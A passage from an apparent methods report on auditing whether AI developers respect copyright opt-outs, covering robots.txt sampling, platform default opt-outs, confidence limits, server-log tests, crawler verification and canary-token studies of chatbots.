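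| Slovak registry sample | On the Common Crawl list | Not on the list | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sites | 2,010 | 5,777 | 7,787 |
| Sites that opt out | 59 | 276 | 335 |
| Opt-out rate | 2.94% | 4.78% | 4.30% |
| Of which: block CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% | 2.13% |
| Of which: do not name CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% | 2.17% |

The opt-out rate is lower on the list than off it because of sites that block CCBot. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so those sites rarely appear in its records or in any list made from them. Opt-outs that don't block CCBot are about as common on the list as off it. Measured on the list alone, the Slovak opt-out rate is too low by 1.36 percentage points, or about a third of the true rate. The list is even worse for finding individual opted-out sites, since it contains only 59 of the 335 (18%).

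Lawenda admits that the result is nearly true by definition, but its size matters to anyone planning an audit. The two samples also contain different kinds of opt-outs. Files written for a single site account for 22% of opt-outs on the Slovak list and 47% in the registry sample, so an auditor working from the list would mostly be testing how a developer handles platform defaults.

Whether the gap is a fault depends on where the developer gets its web data. If all of it comes from Common Crawl, sites that block CCBot are mostly absent from that data, and a Common Crawl list is a sensible sampling frame. The list is a poor frame for a developer with its own crawler, because it omits many of the sites that crawler should avoid.

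Older crawls partly make up for the opted-out sites that recent crawls miss. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in 353,000 robots.txt files of sites in CommonPool, although CommonPool comes from Common Crawl. The owners probably opted out after Common Crawl had copied their pages, as the paper also suggests. Lawenda's Polish data show a similar pattern. Of the domains from the three recent crawls, 1.32% opted out, compared with 3.40% of those from earlier crawls and 7.78% of those found through links. Where a registry keeps its list private, a regulator could ask for it, and other auditors can combine old and new crawls with link discovery, though nobody knows how close that comes to a random sample.

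### Opt-outs written by a platform

Many website owners have never written a robots.txt file, because their shop platform, hosting company or content delivery network does it for them. A *delegated opt-out* is an opt-out signal that such a company writes for its customers. Lawenda identified these by comparing each site's file with the templates of known platforms, and separated defaults, which apply unless the customer changes them, from options that the customer must switch on.

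Platform and hosting defaults produced 78% of Czech opt-outs, 71% of Slovak ones and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from the e-commerce platform Shoptet. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the opt-out line first appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which looks like a single software release. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

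Defaults reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while options that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. The second figure is probably too low because Cloudflare's optional file blocks CCBot, so the Common Crawl lists leave out most sites that use it. In the Slovak registry sample, 46 of the 47 sites using the file were missing from the list. The difference between defaults and options is still very large.

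It is disputed whether a delegated opt-out expresses the rightholder's choice. Cloudflare (2025) holds that its customers' signals do, writing that customers who turned on its managed robots.txt, for more than 3.8 million domains, "have chosen" to refuse AI training. That is easy to accept when a customer has turned the setting on. Cloudflare declined to guess whether the same customers also objected to live retrieval, and sent no signal about it.

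A preselected setting is a harder case, but there are some reasons to count it. The merchant chose the platform and can change the setting. About 1% of Shoptet shops carry a line that permits every use, so a few merchants evidently found it. German case law also offers some support. In the LAION case, Hamburg's appeal court attributed the agency's reservation to the photographer, as the lower court had, according to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). The Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on the further appeal on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), but it may not address this point.

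On the other hand, Article 4(3) requires the rightholder to reserve the use expressly, and a preselected setting that the merchant never opened is weak evidence of an express reservation. The photographer had hired an agency to market his work, whereas a merchant hires Shoptet to run a shop. The merchant may not own the rights either, since product photographs often belong to the manufacturer. Lawenda suggests surveying merchants on whether they know the setting exists. Until someone does, there is little evidence about what they want.

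A crawler cannot detect who chose an opt-out setting, so delegated opt-outs are as good as any others for testing whether it obeys the signals it reads. They matter differently when an auditor counts violations of rightholders' wishes. Reporting them separately serves both purposes and keeps one company's decision from dominating the result. Cloudflare's Content-Signal line, which Shoptet uses, accounts for 81% of Czech opt-outs, so a crawler that obeyed every rule addressed to it by name but ignored that line would miss most of them. The same crawler would look much better in Germany, where most opt-outs block crawlers by name.

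The auditor also needs to record the platform and the date, because defaults change quickly. In July, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from 15 September new domains would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. By late August the plan had changed. According to Lee's *Say it once*, new customers who say they earn money from advertisements get a "no training" preference by default, and other new customers get no blocks. Cloudflare will also ask users of the older managed file to confirm their preferences, and a confirmed preference is much better evidence of a choice than an untouched default.

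### Choosing sites from the frame

A simple random sample wastes most of the auditor's effort, because opt-outs are rare. At the German rate, 10,000 random sites would include about 70 that opt out, and finding 300 would require checking roughly 43,000. Fetching robots.txt takes little effort, so the auditor can check a very large number of sites first and then draw the sample for the resource-intensive tests from those that opted out. To count wrongful exclusions, the auditor needs a second sample from sites that did not opt out. Where opt-outs apply to works instead of web addresses, the auditor samples works from a catalogue, such as a picture agency's, and looks for copies.

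It also helps to divide the opted-out sites into groups, called strata, and sample from each. Suppose an auditor of the Czech web tests 100 sites whose opt-out is a platform default and 100 whose opt-out is not, and finds 2 misses in the first group and 20 in the second. Pooling the two groups gives a miss rate of 11%. But defaults make up 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, so the correct estimate for that list is 0.78 × 2% + 0.22 × 20%, or about 6%. The auditor should also publish the rate for each group, because the combined estimate doesn't show that the developer ignored one in five of the opt-outs that were not platform defaults.

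Auditors need a separate rule for sites that don't respond. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of 504 publishers in which 41.3% block CCBot, keeps publishers in the count even when their robots.txt blocks the survey's own crawler. Dropping them would remove the publishers most likely to opt out and make every percentage too low. Mehri and colleagues list unreachable sites separately, and note that seven sites they counted as unrestricted may have had a firewall that blocked their program.

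An auditor could copy much of the rest of their procedure. They fixed the version of the directory, the rules for reading each file and the random seed before the main data collection. Their company sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, so outsiders have good reason to want those choices made in advance. The protection is incomplete, because they kept the plan in their own repository and had already fetched three sites in a pilot before they saved the first version that outsiders can check.

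### Zero violations in 300 draws

Suppose an auditor tests 300 independently drawn, validly reserved items and the developer has used none of them. If the true rate of missed opt-outs is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. At a rate of 1% it is about 4.9%, so a developer that misses one opt-out in a hundred would still pass such a test about once in twenty attempts. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the p for which the chance equals 5%:

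```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%
```

If a random sample contains no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3 divided by the number of draws. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 draws without a violation. A low limit matters at scale, because a crawler with a violation rate of 1% would ignore the opt-out on about 10,000 of every million reserved pages it encounters.

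Published limits are often slightly higher because researchers tend to report two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end. For no violations in 300, such an interval has an upper limit of 1.2%. If the auditor does find violations, an interval such as the Wilson score interval, which Mehri and colleagues use throughout, works well for small counts. Three violations in 300 give a range of 0.3% to 2.9%.

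The same arithmetic applies to the auditor's own software. Lawenda estimated how many opt-outs his classifier had missed. About 7.5% of the sites where it had found nothing contained words that an opt-out would need. A language model labelled 100 of those and found one real opt-out. That result is compatible with a true share of up to 5.45% among these sites, or 0.41% of all reachable sites. The classifier did find opt-outs on 1.33% of sites, so it may have missed up to about a quarter of the total.

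### Several pages from one site

The calculation for 300 draws assumed that they were independent. Pages from one site usually are not, because a crawler reads one robots.txt file and applies it to all of them. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample size = n / design effect
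```

Here n is the number of pages, m is the number drawn from each site, and ρ (rho) measures how alike pages from one site are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than pages from different sites, and 1 if the crawler treats all pages on a site the same way.

If an auditor draws ten pages from each of 30 sites and ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, so the 300 pages carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the auditor finds no violations, the true rate could still be almost 9%. With ρ at 0.2, it could be up to about 2.8%. The auditor can't estimate ρ from a sample without violations, and so has to assume a value or take it from earlier data. Drawing one page per site is usually simpler. Drawing more makes sense when a site has closed only some sections and the auditor wants to know whether the crawler respects the boundary.

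Sites can be clustered too. A crawler that misreads Shoptet's file will misread it on thousands of shops, so 300 Shoptet shops are closer to one observation than to 300. In his analysis of the registry sample, Lawenda grouped sites by the 535 companies that run their name servers, which direct visitors to a domain, and calculated margins of error by resampling whole companies instead of single sites. An auditor can do the same, or limit the number of sites per platform and weight the results afterwards.

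### When few works are reserved

A developer's filter can have low error rates even when most of the works it removes should have been kept. In a corpus of 100,000 works, of which 2,000 are validly reserved, a filter that catches 95% of the reserved works and wrongly drops 2% of the others would remove 1,900 reserved works and 1,960 that should have stayed.

| | Reserved | Not reserved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
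| Filter excludes | 1,900 | 1,960 | 3,860 |
| Filter keeps | 100 | 96,040 | 96,140 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The filter misses 100 reserved works and excludes 1,960 that were free to use, so only 49% of what it excludes was reserved. The base rate, the share of works that are reserved, is so low that the 2% of free works the filter wrongly excludes outnumber the 95% of reserved works it correctly excludes.

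The share of the same filter's exclusions that are correct would depend on how many works in the corpus are reserved. If 60% were reserved, as might happen with a collection of news articles, nearly 99% of the filter's exclusions would be correct. At the German rate of 0.70%, only about 25% would be. A developer that reports how often its exclusions are correct therefore has to report the base rate too, and an auditor should not apply the figure from one corpus to another.

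The low base rate of reserved works also means the auditor should look for missed opt-outs among the reserved works, rather than among all the works the filter kept. If the filter misses 5% of the 2,000 reserved works, an auditor who draws 300 of them and checks what the filter did with each can expect to find about 15 misses. An auditor who draws 300 from the 96,140 works the filter kept has a 73% chance of finding none, because only about one in a thousand of those works is reserved.

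## Testing crawlers with server logs and controlled files

An auditor can test a crawler by changing robots.txt on a site it already visits and checking whether its requests in the server log change. Finding that a crawler never fetched a reserved page is weaker evidence of compliance, because it may not have found the site. For test sites, the auditor can recruit publishers from the sample or build new ones. The auditor records normal traffic, changes the file, waits for crawlers to reread it, identifies each visitor, and compares the new traffic with the old.

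### Recording normal traffic

Each request leaves a line in the server log, such as this invented and slightly shortened one:

```
192.0.2.44 [12/Mar/2026:09:14:07] "GET /archive/lake.html" 200 18734 "GPTBot/1.2"
```

The two numbers after the page are a status code and the number of bytes sent. The code 200 means the server delivered the page, and 403 means it refused. A crawler that requests a closed page and gets a 403 has ignored robots.txt but not copied the page, so the auditor should count such requests separately.

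Publishers have to start saving logs before they have a complaint. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a survey of cultural institutions, few respondents had tracked bot traffic before it caused a crisis. Logs can also be deleted quickly. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one website, used request counts that Cloudflare keeps for about a week, so a program had to collect them every day.

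The baseline also has to be long enough to cover both quiet and busy periods. The cultural institutions reported that bots arrive in brief swarms. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) describes the same pattern among training crawlers, which scrape intensely and then go relatively quiet, and suggests that companies collect data for particular training runs. TollBit monitors bots for publishers and sells them a paywall that charges AI companies for access.

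If a burst of crawling happens to end in the week the publisher changes robots.txt, the drop in traffic will look like compliance. A longer baseline helps, but comparing open and closed sites over the same period helps more. The auditor randomly splits the test sites into two groups, closes one to crawlers through robots.txt, and swaps the groups after a few weeks. A publisher with a single site can close one section and leave a similar one open.

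### Changing the file and waiting

The new file should differ from the old one in only one way, such as an added group that closes `/archive/` to GPTBot. The auditor has to copy the general rules into that group, because GPTBot will stop following the asterisk group once it has its own. The auditor saves the complete file and records the minute it went live.

Some hosting companies block crawlers without the site owner's knowledge, so an auditor can mistake a blocked crawler for one that honors the opt-out. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found that the website builder Weebly refused requests whose user agent was Claudebot or Bytespider. Before the test, an auditor can check for such a block by requesting a page with the crawler's user agent. This check doesn't detect blocks based on the network address. To check for those, the auditor needs baseline visits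 from the real crawler with the status code 200.

Crawlers may then take about a day to notice the new file because they can work from a saved copy. OpenAI states that its search systems can take roughly 24 hours to adjust, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The auditor should therefore exclude the first 24 hours and count all later requests, whether or not the crawler has reread the file. Otherwise, a crawler that never rereads the file would never be counted as violating it.

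### Identifying the visitor

A crawler can send a false user agent, so the auditor has to check who sent each request. The simplest way is to compare the request's IP address with the ranges the crawler's operator publishes. Of the 21 real crawlers that Liu and colleagues examined, only nine had published ranges. For the others, the researchers searched the internet for reports of the same crawler at neighbouring addresses. That method is reasonable for research but gives weak evidence for an accusation.

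Published lists can also be incomplete. TollBit saw about 45 million requests from a user agent called "Google", which Google's documentation did not mention. Some came from an address outside Google's published ranges. The name appeared in the logs when TollBit's staff used Gemini to search the website. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (2025), Cui, Zha and colleagues saw the same name on their server when they used Gemini's Deep Research feature.

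TollBit used reverse DNS to establish that the addresses were Google's. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into network addresses, and a reverse lookup translates an address into a name. If that name is under the operator's domain, the auditor then looks up the name and checks that it points back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, but only a domain's owner can decide which addresses its names point to.

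Signed requests are a newer way to verify a crawler's identity without relying on its address. The operator keeps a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key. Its crawler signs part of each request, such as the site's name and the time, and the server checks the signature against the public key. An impostor without the private key cannot produce a valid signature. However, an operator that wants its crawler to remain anonymous can leave requests unsigned, just as it can use an address outside its published ranges.

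AI visitors that don't identify themselves are the hardest to count. According to TollBit, Perplexity's Comet browser appears to load pages from the user's own computer under Chrome's user agent, so its visits look like a person's in a server log. *FP-Agent* (2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) try to recognise such agents by fingerprinting, or inferring what a visitor is from its technical traits and behaviour. Fingerprints can help estimate how much traffic a log misattributes to people, but they give only a likelihood and seldom identify the company responsible. A canary token, a unique text planted in a page, can sometimes identify the company if the text later appears in a chatbot's answer.

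Strict identification can miss real visits. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* counted only assistant fetches that Cloudflare marked as coming from a verified bot, and no request from Perplexity-User passed that check. Perplexity's count of zero therefore doesn't show whether its assistant read the site. An auditor loses less information by keeping separate totals for visitors with a confirmed identity, visitors that only claim one, and visitors that look automated but give no name.

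The auditor also has to sort crawlers by purpose, because a reservation against training does not cover every visit. *FP-Agent* separates training crawlers, search crawlers, assistants that fetch pages on demand, and agents that browse by themselves. But server logs do not record how a developer uses the pages it collects. OpenAI states that when a site allows both its training crawler and its search crawler, it may use one crawl for both purposes. Separate user agents therefore do not prove that a developer keeps training and search data apart.

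### Comparing the new traffic with the old

The usual summary is a compliance ratio, the share of a crawler's requests that the rule permits. It means little without a baseline. Suppose a publisher closes its archive to GPTBot, and the auditor counts confirmed GPTBot page requests for two weeks before the change and for two weeks after the 24-hour wait. These counts are invented:

| | Open pages | Archive | All pages | Share to open pages |
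|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 160 | 240 | 400 | 40% |
| Under the rule | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The compliance ratio under the rule is 50%. A crawler that ignored the file would have scored about 40%, the share of its requests that went to open pages before the rule existed. Requests to the archive fell by more than half, but requests to open pages also fell, so part of the decline was unrelated to the rule. At the old proportions, the crawler would have made 150 requests to the archive for every 100 to open pages. It made 100, a third fewer.

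A two-proportion z-test shows whether chance could explain the change from 40% to 50%:

```
pooled share   = (160 + 100) / (400 + 200) = 0.433
standard error = √(0.433 × 0.567 × (1/400 + 1/200)) = 0.043
z              = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.043 = 2.33
```

If the rule had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time, which many researchers would call significant. But the formula assumes that requests are independent, and crawlers tend to fetch neighbouring pages in bursts. If this clustering produces a design effect of 4, the standard error doubles, z falls to about 1.17 and the probability rises to about 24%. The auditor would then have no good evidence that GPTBot reacted to the file. The auditor can avoid guessing the design effect by resampling whole days of traffic instead of single requests.

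The significance test only concerns whether the file influenced the crawler. If the reservation was valid and no licence or other exception applied, the 100 archive pages fetched under the rule are 100 missed opt-outs, whether or not the improvement was statistically significant.

### Four versions of one file

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Wenger and colleagues applied the before-and-after design to their own institution's websites, where they observed 130 self-identified crawlers. They published four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first was a permissive baseline, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third disallowed everything except one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. They calculated compliance ratios for named crawlers and for categories such as AI search crawlers and AI assistants.

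Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and some crawlers never fetched robots.txt. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a later study of AI search agents based on server logs, highlights the finding that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. This is a problem for publishers who rely on robots.txt to stay out of AI search. It matters less for training opt-outs, since companies generally run separate crawlers for training.

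The fall in compliance is harder to interpret because each version of the file needed its own measure. Compliance with the 30-second rule was the share of requests that came at least 30 seconds after the previous one, so a crawler that visits once an hour scores 100% even if it never reads the rule. The 30-second delay is also not part of the current robots.txt specification, so a company can ignore it and still follow the specification. Under the one-directory rule, every visit to that directory counts as compliance, including visits the crawler would have made anyway.

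When the whole site is closed, every page request breaks the rule, and the only permitted request left to count is the one for robots.txt itself. Kim and colleagues therefore used the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt. The measure works for a crawler that reads the file once and then takes hundreds of pages, which scores close to zero. It works badly for several other kinds of behaviour, as these invented two-week counts show:

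| Behaviour on a fully closed site | Requests for robots.txt | Requests for pages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file daily and takes nothing | 14 | 0 | 100% |
| Read the file just before the two weeks began and stays away | 0 | 0 | None |
| Rereads the file before each page and takes the page anyway | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Reads the file hourly and takes one page a day | 336 | 14 | 96% |
| Reads the file once and takes one page | 1 | 1 | 50% |
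| Takes pages under one name and reads the file under another | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A crawler that stays away completely gets no score, so it drops out of its category's average, which then looks worse than the category's actual behavior. A crawler that checks robots.txt very often and still takes a page every day looks nearly perfect. A crawler working from a saved copy of the file leaves no trace if it stays away. If it takes pages during the first day based on the old file, it scores zero, although the specification allows it to use that copy.

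The last row matters for crawlers that never fetched robots.txt. An operator may read the file once and share the result among several crawlers, so a missing request does not prove that the operator never checked. If the crawler takes closed pages, whether the operator checked makes no practical difference to the publisher. If it takes none, the missing request is not evidence against it.

Instead of the share, it is better to report whether the crawler read robots.txt during the test and how many closed pages it fetched after the first 24 hours, compared with the number expected from the baseline and from sites that stayed open. A crawler that made 400 requests before the closure and none afterwards, while still visiting the open sites, has almost certainly obeyed. If it made only two requests before the closure and none afterwards, the test can't establish whether it obeyed.

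Another weakness is that the rules became stricter over eight weeks, so any general change in the crawlers' activity during that time could look like an effect of strictness. An auditor who repeats the experiment could apply the versions of the rules in a different random order on each site. The finding that stricter rules get less compliance is still plausible, because a crawler's operator gives up much more by leaving a site than by slowing down.

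### Small test sites in 2024 and 2025

Liu and colleagues built two small websites and linked to them from their own pages. One site's robots.txt file blocked all crawlers with a single asterisk rule, and the other's blocked every AI crawler by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them respected the files, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider, run by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read robots.txt and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although the researchers had not asked ChatGPT about the site.

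In November 2024 they also prompted AI assistants to visit. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read the file and stopped. The researchers then turned to the small third-party apps available inside ChatGPT. They tried the 5,000 most popular, asked each to fetch a page from a test site, and grouped the apps that shared a network address or a domain. That left 23 separate crawlers:

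| Behaviour of the third-party assistant crawler | Number |
|---|---|
| Read robots.txt and obeyed it | 1 |
| Tried to read the file but had a programming error | 1 |
| Usually did not read the file | 1 |
| Never read the file | 20 |

At that time, the big companies' own crawlers mostly obeyed, while small developers' tools mostly did not check. A regulator that tests only the best-known crawlers would miss the small developers' tools. But the passive results come from two obscure sites, and most of the crawlers the researchers had listed never visited them. Both sites were also closed to AI crawlers, so the study could not measure how many pages the seven obedient crawlers would have taken if allowed.

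Cui and colleagues got a different result for ChatGPT-User four months after Liu's prompted test. They set up a server whose robots.txt let the assistant read everything except one directory, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page inside that directory. Their log for 28 March 2025 shows requests for robots.txt and the forbidden page within the same second, and the server delivered both. At the time, OpenAI said in its documentation that site owners could opt out of ChatGPT-User through robots.txt.

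OpenAI may have changed the assistant between the two tests, or the assistant may have handled a closed directory differently from a closed site. The two requests came so close together that the software may also have sent both at once, without waiting for the rules. One log with two lines is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the request fifty times, with the closed directory and the closed site in random order, would have taken an afternoon. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed the promise on 9 December 2025 and now states that robots.txt may not apply when a user prompts the visit, while Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect the file.

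### TollBit's bypass rates

Auditors can learn little from test sites about how crawlers treat large publishers, but TollBit has logs from thousands of publishers' sites. TollBit reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. According to Digiday, the figure was 30% by the last quarter of 2025, and ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 42%. TollBit's *State of the Bots: The Bad Bots* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. PPC Land reports from it that about 15% of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that those sites had closed.

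These figures do not form a trend, because the last one is a share of fetchers on European sites, while the earlier ones are shares of requests everywhere. The earlier figures are also hard to compare with each other, because the bypass rate divides requests for closed pages by all AI requests, including those for open pages. If a crawler takes the same 1,000 pages every day and publishers close first 130 and later 300 of them, the rate rises from 13% to 30% although the crawler has not changed. Many publishers were adding restrictions in this period. Like Kim and colleagues' measure for closed sites, the rate also misses crawlers that obey by staying away, since they make no requests.

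PPC Land also reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt. TollBit counts every request for a closed page as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised. This is a fair measure of what publishers experience, but Bytespider is the most relevant of the three to an audit of training opt-outs. Liu and colleagues list it as a training crawler, Youbot as a search crawler and ChatGPT-User as an assistant.

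The sample may not represent publishers in general either. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that it includes 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. According to the same article, crawlers ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's, and scraped the European site four times as much. A year earlier, TollBit had found that European sites received 27% fewer AI requests than American ones. The reversal could be due to a real change in crawling, new customers joining TollBit's network, or the switch to medians. Data from Cloudflare and the security company DataDome do not show the same gap in scraping.

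TollBit sells publishers a paywall, so it earns more when they believe that robots.txt has failed. Its logs are still worth using because few others have comparable data, but its percentages should be checked against the underlying counts. An outside auditor would need the number of closed pages per site, the date of each robots.txt change and the rule for identifying bots to recompute the rate for training crawlers alone and over a fixed group of sites.

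### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent protocol, Cloudflare found that Perplexity used undeclared user agents and rotating networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers with firewall rules. When Cloudflare staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it returned details of their content.

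Cloudflare reported that after a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from a visitor that claimed to be Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare estimated three to six million such requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, which may be why the website study described earlier found no verified requests from Perplexity-User.

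Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. It said the millions of requests came from Browserbase, a company that rents out automated browsers, and that Perplexity used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Apart from the log evidence, it disputed how the rule applies, arguing that an assistant is not a crawler when it fetches a page because a person asked for it.

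The reply casts serious doubt on the estimate of volume, because many companies can rent the same browsers and a generic Chrome user agent at a rented address does not identify the customer. The reply does much less to weaken the test on the new domains. Nobody else had an obvious reason to visit those sites at the moment Cloudflare asked its questions, and a handful of test fetches would fit easily within 45,000 requests a day. So the evidence is fairly strong that Perplexity obtained closed pages through some undeclared visitor, but weak on how often it did so.

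Both companies had money at stake. Perplexity's product depends on access to current web pages. Cloudflare sells bot blocking and, a month before the accusation, had introduced a scheme for charging AI crawlers. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* promotes the company's own enforcement as "far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt". An independent auditor could repeat the test on new domains without help from either company, but would need Browserbase's records to determine which customer sent each of the millions of other requests.

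## Testing chatbots that fetch pages on request

A publisher whose log shows no visits from a chatbot's crawler may still find its articles in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot can get a page from a search engine that crawled it, from a copy stored for an earlier user, or through a request that looks like it came from an ordinary browser. The auditor therefore has to question the chatbot and trace its answers back to a particular visit.

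### What the log leaves out

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports tests that researchers ran between September and November 2026 on two websites of their own, with unguessable codes written into the pages. They gave the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI the address of a page and asked for one of its codes, then used a second account to ask for a different code on the same page. All three services answered correctly in every completed trial, and the log showed no new request, so the services had stored the page fetched for one customer and used it to answer another.

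Chatbots can answer from stored copies of pages that are days or weeks old. When researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the new version after about 30 minutes, but Anthropic's and xAI's stayed out of date for a day or more. On busy public homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found Claude still using a copy after 16 days, when the test ended. An auditor who asks a question and sees no request in the log therefore can't conclude that the answer came from training, because the chatbot may have fetched the page days earlier for someone else.

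A request in the log doesn't prove that the chatbot used the fetched page in its answer. After OpenAI had fetched the changed page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still contained the old text.

Some fetchers are also hard to recognise. xAI's fetcher sent browser user agents and made a median of six requests per question, and its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 IP addresses on about 1,260 networks. The researchers could attribute these requests only because each URL ended in a tag assigned to one service. Auditors can copy this method. All three services treated a URL with a new random tag as a new page, so no older copy could interfere. But the method only works for pages the auditor asks about, and it doesn't show how a chatbot finds a publisher's articles when a reader asks a general question.

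### A different text for every visitor

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced chatbots' answers back to the crawlers that had collected the information. They registered 20 new domains and wrote a site for each about an invented person or company. Every site had ten blanks, such as a painter's birthplace or an energy drink's flavours, which the server filled with different words, called canary tokens, for each visitor. If a chatbot later repeated a birthplace that only Googlebot had received, the chatbot had probably got it through Google.

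The researchers treated two requests as coming from the same visitor if they had the same user agent and came from the same network. A returning visitor saw the same tokens. To help crawlers find the sites, the researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave and placed hidden links on four other websites.

After two months, in March and April 2026, they gave each of 22 chatbots two prompts about each site. The first described the person or company without giving any tokens, told the chatbot to search the internet, and asked one question for each blank. The second asked whether the site had other versions with different details. Four chatbots, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, returned nothing about the sites, which left 18.

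A program then searched the answers for tokens. It linked a chatbot to a visitor only if the answers contained at least two of that visitor's tokens, since a chatbot can produce one by chance. The researchers also discarded numbers, tokens that were part of a longer token, and tokens that two visitors had received. In the first round, this removed 928 of 2,325 tokens, or 40%.

They drew each token from at least 1,000 possible values, so they put the chance of one accidental match at about one in a thousand and of two at about one in a million. That is the risk for one particular visitor and one particular pair of blanks. The average site had 592 visitors, and an invented answer could match any of them. Suppose a chatbot guessed all ten answers at random from lists as short as the study's shortest, which had 4,761 entries. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the chance that two of them match the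 same visitor is:

```
45 × 592 / 4761² ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 850
```

Each round had 440 conversations, one for each pairing of 22 chatbots and 20 sites, so a false match somewhere would be unsurprising if the chatbots always guessed. But they often reply that they found nothing, and most of the links rest on far more than two tokens. Claude's answers contained 88 tokens that Brave's crawler had received, spread over all 20 sites. The weakest links are less secure, such as the chatbot Solar's links to the Safari and Firefox user agents, which each rest on two tokens from a single site. An auditor should look for matches on several sites before accusing a company.

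### Content that arrives through search engines

Seiden and colleagues report that 10 of the 18 chatbots gave answers containing content collected by search engines' crawlers. But their detailed results list nine chatbots that used another company's search engine, or eleven if Gemini and Copilot, whose owners run search engines themselves, are included. They checked that the crawlers were genuine. Every matched Googlebot visit came from Google's main network, and Brave's search results displayed tokens that had gone to the same network as its crawler.

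Some of these arrangements were publicly known, such as Claude's use of Brave, but others were not, including Perplexity's and Qwen's use of content that Googlebot had collected. Six chatbots also returned tokens that had gone to visitors with ordinary browser user agents. Kimi was the most extreme and appears to rotate through a long list of these user agents.

For Claude, Seiden and colleagues found only Brave's tokens, so a publisher could have blocked all three of Anthropic's own bots by name and still appeared in Claude's answers. *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, however, found that Anthropic's own fetcher, Claude-User, visited its test sites. The results probably differ because Seiden and colleagues described a site and told the chatbot to search, while the other study gave it an exact address to fetch. An audit needs both kinds of question, because a chatbot may use its own fetcher for one and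 a search engine for the other.

A publisher that wants to keep chatbots from getting its pages through search may have to leave search results altogether. According to the German article *Google* (Dobler, 2026), Google holds that robots.txt governs access to a page, not its use in AI. PPC Land reports that the marketing firm BuzzStream examined 4 million citations from ChatGPT and Google's AI products and found a weak link between blocking crawlers and being cited less. Access through search may help explain this finding.

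Outsiders can also check the sources that chatbots cite, which doesn't require setting up a website. The *LLM Citation Compliance Report* (2026) collected 24,127 citations from 330 prompts and compared each with the cited site's robots.txt. The site blocked the provider's training crawler in 7.8% of cases and the provider's live-search bot in only 2.1%. Only the second figure is relevant to answers that used live search. Even those cases are weak evidence of a violation, since the provider may have taken the page from someone else's index.

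### After the sites closed

Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and left the other ten running with a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers. They repeated their questions after one and two weeks. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both groups, and it resumed when the sites reopened.

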